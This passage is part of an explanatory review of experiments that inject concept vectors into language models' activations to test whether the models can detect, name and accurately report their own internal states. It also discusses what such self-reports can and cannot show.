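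Lindsey sets four conditions for an introspective report. It must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that influence must not pass through words the model has already produced. It must also come from an internal representation of being in that state, instead of translating the state directly into words. A report would fail this last condition if someone stimulated neurons that make a model more likely to say "love", asked what it was thinking about, and the model completed "I am thinking about" with "love" only because of the stimulation. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence that this condition is met. He concludes that models have some functional awareness of their internal states, but that it is unreliable and depends on context. He does not claim that they have human-like self-awareness or subjective experience, and he warns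 that they may invent details, such as how intense an injected thought felt.

### Noticing and naming

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected the concepts at many layers and strengths, running more than 60,000 trials on Qwen alone. The ranges below run from the worst layer to the best and include only coherent answers.

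| Model | Reported an injected thought | Named the right concept | False alarms without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Qwen reported injections most often at layer 30 but named them most accurately at layer 70, so its two highest figures come from different trials. The number of trials without an injection was also small. A model that actually had a 10% false-alarm rate would still have about a 4% chance of producing no false alarms in 30 such trials.

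When Qwen reported a thought but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases, or 74.8%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when told to name a word, but only 2.4% when told to pick a random word. Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this account, the models name the right concept only because the injection makes them more likely to produce that word.

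Such a model could pass a test meant for knowledge of the particular thought. Suppose a network has an alarm that responds to unusual activations of any kind, and it goes off on half of all injections and never otherwise. When it goes off, the network outputs "yes" and then a word to complete its answer. The injection has separately raised the probability of the planted word, so the network outputs that word a quarter of the time and usually outputs "apple" the rest of the time. In 800 injections, this network would report 400 thoughts, name 100 of them correctly and give no false alarms.

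Its success rate of 12.5% is about 100 times what it would get by guessing among 821 words. But neither the alarm nor the push towards a word carries information about both whether researchers planted a concept and which one they planted. Requiring the model to report an injection before naming the concept doesn't rule out this mechanism, because the alarm can produce the "yes" first. Lindsey finds it unsurprising that a model talks about an injected concept, since steering normally has that effect. He thinks the interesting result is that the model notices an injection at all, and suggests that it might do so by detecting anomalies.

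The wrong guesses are weaker evidence for this account than they first appear. The language model that graded the answers was told to accept any related word, such as "birds" for a sparrow, so the guesses it marked wrong were almost bound to be unrelated to the injected concept. This lenient grading also inflates the naming rates. Still, if the models had partial information about the concept, their wrong guesses should vary with it more than Qwen's did.

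### Clues, timing and an injection that stops

If noticing and naming are separate, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other much. Lederman and Mahowald tried this by adding a clue to the conversation. In the standard prompt, the model's reply to the explanation of the experiment is "Ok." They replaced that reply with the concept itself, such as "Bread."

The clue helped with naming more than with noticing at every layer. Qwen's largest gain in naming was 17.7 percentage points, from 6.1% to 23.8%, and its largest gain in noticing was 11.4 points, from 22.7% to 34.1%. For Llama, the largest gains were 9.3 and 7.8 points. The models still never reported a thought when none had been injected, so the odd word alone did not cause such reports. The models apparently used the text to name something they had detected in another way. But noticing improved too, so the clue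 doesn't completely separate the two abilities.

They also stopped Qwen's injection at the end of the question, so that it wasn't directly steering the answer. Qwen reported injected thoughts about as often as before. When the injection was at layers 50 to 90, it mentioned the planted concept much less often, as expected if continued steering had been producing the word. At layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often it mentioned the concept. Qwen detected injections best at a layer in this range, so continued steering can't explain all the correct answers. But activations from the question remain available while the model answers, and they may still have favoured the planted word.

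In a further experiment, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers. Correct names came later, after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for those at layer 35. This delay fits better with Qwen starting from a default guess, which steering sometimes overrides before Qwen says it. If Qwen had identified the concept when it noticed the injection, correct names would have no obvious reason to come later than wrong ones.

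### Hands, cows and strange prompts

An injection might make a model more likely to agree with odd claims in general. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this with plain questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. But when asked whether it had a special interest in fruit, Qwen answered "yes" 22.7% of the time under injection.

Qwen gave more false answers to questions framed like the original experiment. In one version, the prompt said that on half of the trials a researcher would give the model the feeling of having hands. With an injection at layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen reported having hands 29% of the time. It also said "yes" 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the rate for injected thoughts at the same layer, so agreeableness doesn't explain every report, though it could explain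 many of them.

In another control, Qwen and Llama had to say whether a different model, shown in a transcript, had received an injection. They had no evidence about that model, but at many layers they said "yes" about as often as they did about themselves. At some early layers, they said "yes" much less often about the other model. Lederman and Mahowald once took that gap as evidence that the models had direct access to their own states, but withdrew this reading after finding that the models also reported few injections in themselves when the prompts were equally long. Prompt length seems to have caused much of the gap.

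Smaller models sometimes show only a general tendency to answer "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injecting a thought into Llama-3.1-8B raised its preference for "yes" when it was asked about the thought, but raised it just as much on plainly false statements. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight models of up to 15 billion parameters with several kinds of internal change. The models' reports distinguished real changes from sham ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5007.

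The information was still present in the activations. In the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the size of the change, a linear probe detected it with accuracies of 75% and 95.8%. A model trained to report such changes got all 100 real and all 100 sham trials right, even though the real changes used directions absent from its training. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence distinguished real from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.647. A model's failure to report a state is therefore weak evidence that the state is absent or undetectable.

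In the original design, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so even a perfect score would not show which one the model was detecting. Singh and colleagues separated them with a *gaslight* condition, in which the prompt alone pushes the model towards a concept. The resulting state may be unusual, but nobody has injected anything. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to tell prompting from injection. Their reports seem to have depended more on whether the state was unusual than on what caused it.

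Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Introspection* that an unusual prompt changes a model's activations, as an intervention does. A model that confuses the two may have access to the change but be wrong about its source. This seems a fair defence of the claim that models have some internal access, but it doesn't support the claim that they detect interventions as such.

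### Information about which concept

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer the most direct evidence against a purely content-agnostic account. They injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking about the injection. They fixed the words of the model's first reply in advance, so the model could not infer the injection from a strange remark of its own. It could detect the injection only through activations stored from the earlier text.

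With a plain prompt, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on average. But the model did about equally well when the prompt wrongly said that researchers had retrained its weights, so it probably couldn't tell what they had done.

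To find out whether the activations carried information about the content, the researchers injected one of nine concepts and had the model answer with a number from a randomly ordered list of all nine. They calculated the *mutual information* between the injected concept and the answer, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit, and learning which of nine equally likely concepts someone chose gives log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The mutual information was 0.61 bits with the plain prompt, 1.05 with the added document, and 1.66 with the best of 24 prompts.

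The figures come from a layer near the end of the network, where the signal was stronger than in the final output. A high figure also doesn't require correct answers. If a model always answered "cats" when bread was injected and "bread" when cats was injected, it would be wrong about both every time, but its answers would still reveal which concept was injected. In the condition with 1.05 bits, the model identified programming 99.7% of the time and truth 95.6%, but bread only 0.2%. Averaged over the nine concepts, it was right about 30% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. "Programming" and "truth" made up three-quarters of its answers.

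Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may raise the probability of a concept without the model recognising anything about its own state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues answer that a raised probability for the word "truth" wouldn't alone lead the model to answer "6", especially when the position of "truth" on the list keeps changing. Their argument rules out a simple tendency to say the word. But if a trace of the injected concept remained in the stored activations, it could make the matching item on the list stand out, and the model could then give that item's number. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this possibility. They also report that the information about which concept was injected was highest under prompts where the model could not tell whether an injection had occurred.

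The experiment therefore shows that later processing can use the content of an earlier injection, which an anomaly signal without content could not explain. It doesn't show that the model represents that content as planted. Detection and naming improved together across prompts in this model (correlation 0.68), but the correlation was not significant in either of two larger models.

Lindsey found another effect that depends on content. He forced a model's reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident, but Claude Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word if he had injected the vector for "bread" into its activations before the reply. A vector for a different word did not have the same effect, so the model must have been comparing the reply with something specific in its earlier state. Its claim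 to have meant the word was still false, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

A model can also mistake an injected concept for something in its input. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests this in models that accept images. The model must name the main object in a picture, report whether a concept was injected, and name that concept. Scoring the three answers separately can reveal, for example, a model that detects an injected "airplane" but reports one in a picture of a laptop.

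### From the injection to the answer

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how an injection leads to a report in Gemma3-27B. Lindsey was one of the researchers. They broke the network's calculations into small components called features and found two groups that seem to matter for noticing:

- *Gates*, in later layers, favour the answer "no". They are most active when there is no injection.
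- *Evidence carriers*, mostly in the layers just after the injection, respond more strongly as the injection grows. They suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes".

Resetting the most important gates to their normal values during an injection lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting them to their injected values without an injection raised it to as much as 25.1%. This is good evidence that the gates affect the report. The evidence for the carriers is less complete. Disabling them roughly doubled the main gate's activity, but disabling the highest-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and no small group seems essential.

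This mechanism suggests a compromise between the rival accounts. Some carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite, while others respond to many concepts, but all of them act on a common set of gates. The path to "yes" therefore starts with some information about content and discards most of it, so the answer can indicate that a concept was injected but reveals little about which one. Naming the concept depends largely on other parts of the network. When the researchers had already supplied the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought", resetting the gates reduced the naming rate only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

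The researchers also tested whether certain concepts simply push the model towards "yes" along a single direction. They swapped the part of the vector along that direction between concepts the model usually noticed and ones it usually missed. This lowered detection of the usually noticed concepts from 66.1% to 39.0%, but swapping everything except that part lowered it nearly as much, to 44.4%. A push along a single direction therefore explains at most part of the model's detection.

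In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten labelled words and asked the model which one, with "none" as another option, so a push towards "yes" would not be enough to answer correctly. They scored only the first token of the answer. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, three fairly small models chose the right position on 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. Accuracy was below chance with random vectors of the same size, and low when the concept was inserted as an ordinary word. Performance also depended heavily on the labels. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" on 97% of uninjected trials when the labels were letters in order, but on only 13% when they were shuffled digits.

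A vector for bread has no obvious connection to the label "6", so the right answers suggest that the report followed the location of the change. The models could still be detecting that something changed, and where, without identifying what was injected. Zou and colleagues found a few components that helped select the position. When they redirected these components' attention towards another word, the models most often named that word instead, although nothing had been injected there. The reports evidently depend on a specific internal mechanism, and an error in that mechanism can make them false.

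These abilities also depend on training. Before its later training, Gemma3-27B reported an injected thought about 42% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, Macar and colleagues found that the ability to distinguish the two cases first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing a direction involved in refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. So how often a model reports an injected thought depends on both what it can detect and what it has learned to say about itself.

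### Asking for a number

Researchers often ask models to rate their own states, such as how happy they are from 0 to 9. Unlike an injected concept, such a state has no known value to check the rating against, so in *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared the ratings with probe readings. They studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models over 100 conversations of ten turns each. They built each probe from the difference between activations under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or sad. Steering along the probes usually changed the models' replies as expected.

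The ratings hardly followed the probe readings taken before the question. During a conversation, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the corresponding readings fell. Even in the cases with a significant positive relationship, these earlier readings explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings. Readings taken at the start of the answer explained 13.6%.

The question itself changed the readings, typically by 3.1 standard deviations compared with readings at the same point after an ordinary message. A question about the length of the previous reply changed them as much, so part of the change may come from preparing to give a number, and it needn't mean that the question changed anything like a mood. The later readings may also have picked up the number the model was about to give.

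The ratings depended on the states that the probes measured. Steering along the matching probe moved them by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average. But a rating was most strongly related to its own probe in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and chance would give about eight. A finer comparison slightly favored the matching probe. The models also rated their own states similarly to the user's. A self-rating can therefore depend on something internal without tracking the quantity it is supposed to measure, as did the trained confidence that followed how concentrated a model's answers were.

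Ratings were not more closely related to earlier readings in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. Martorell and Bianchi used one wording for each state and did not let the models reason before answering, so other methods might work better. Their results are a reason to check a rating against the state the model was in before the question, instead of treating the rating as a measurement.

### What a self-report is evidence of

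How useful a model's report is depends on which alternatives to an injection are being considered. At its best layer, Qwen reported 53.9% of injections and gave no false alarms in 30 trials without an injection. Even if its true false-alarm rate were 10%, a "yes" would multiply the odds of an injection by about five, while a "no" would only roughly halve them because Qwen missed nearly half of the injections. A "yes" may not help at all in telling an injection from a strange prompt, since models often respond the same way to both.

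The injection experiments show that some reports depend on internal changes, and sometimes on the location or content of those changes. They don't show that a model can explain why it gave an answer or describe its goals, so a tester who wants to rely on a report needs evidence about that kind of report. Most of these experiments also planted states that would never occur in ordinary use. Even calling the planted state "a thought about bread" assumes an account of what gives the state its content, which the injection doesn't provide.

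Accurate reports also don't show how a model produces them. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very reliable without representing the system's own states. To distinguish it from real self-monitoring, researchers would need tests where the two would give different results, and probably evidence about the mechanism.

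These experiments don't settle whether a model has experiences. Researchers can add a vector for bread to a model's activations and compare the model's report with what they added, but they have no way to plant an experience and confirm that it is there. A model trained on human writing could describe feelings whether or not it had any, and later training could teach it to deny them either way.

Theories of consciousness also disagree about what introspection would show. Lindsey notes that higher-order theories require a system to represent its own mental states, while theories that emphasise biology may treat introspective mechanisms as irrelevant. Lederman and Mahowald mention a version of the higher-order view on which introspective access may be enough for conscious experience, but do not take a position on whether they found the right kind of access. Even on that view, a mechanism that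 flags unusual activations might not count as representing a mental state. The absence of a report also wouldn't show that there was no experience, since people who can't speak or write can presumably still introspect, as Lindsey points out.
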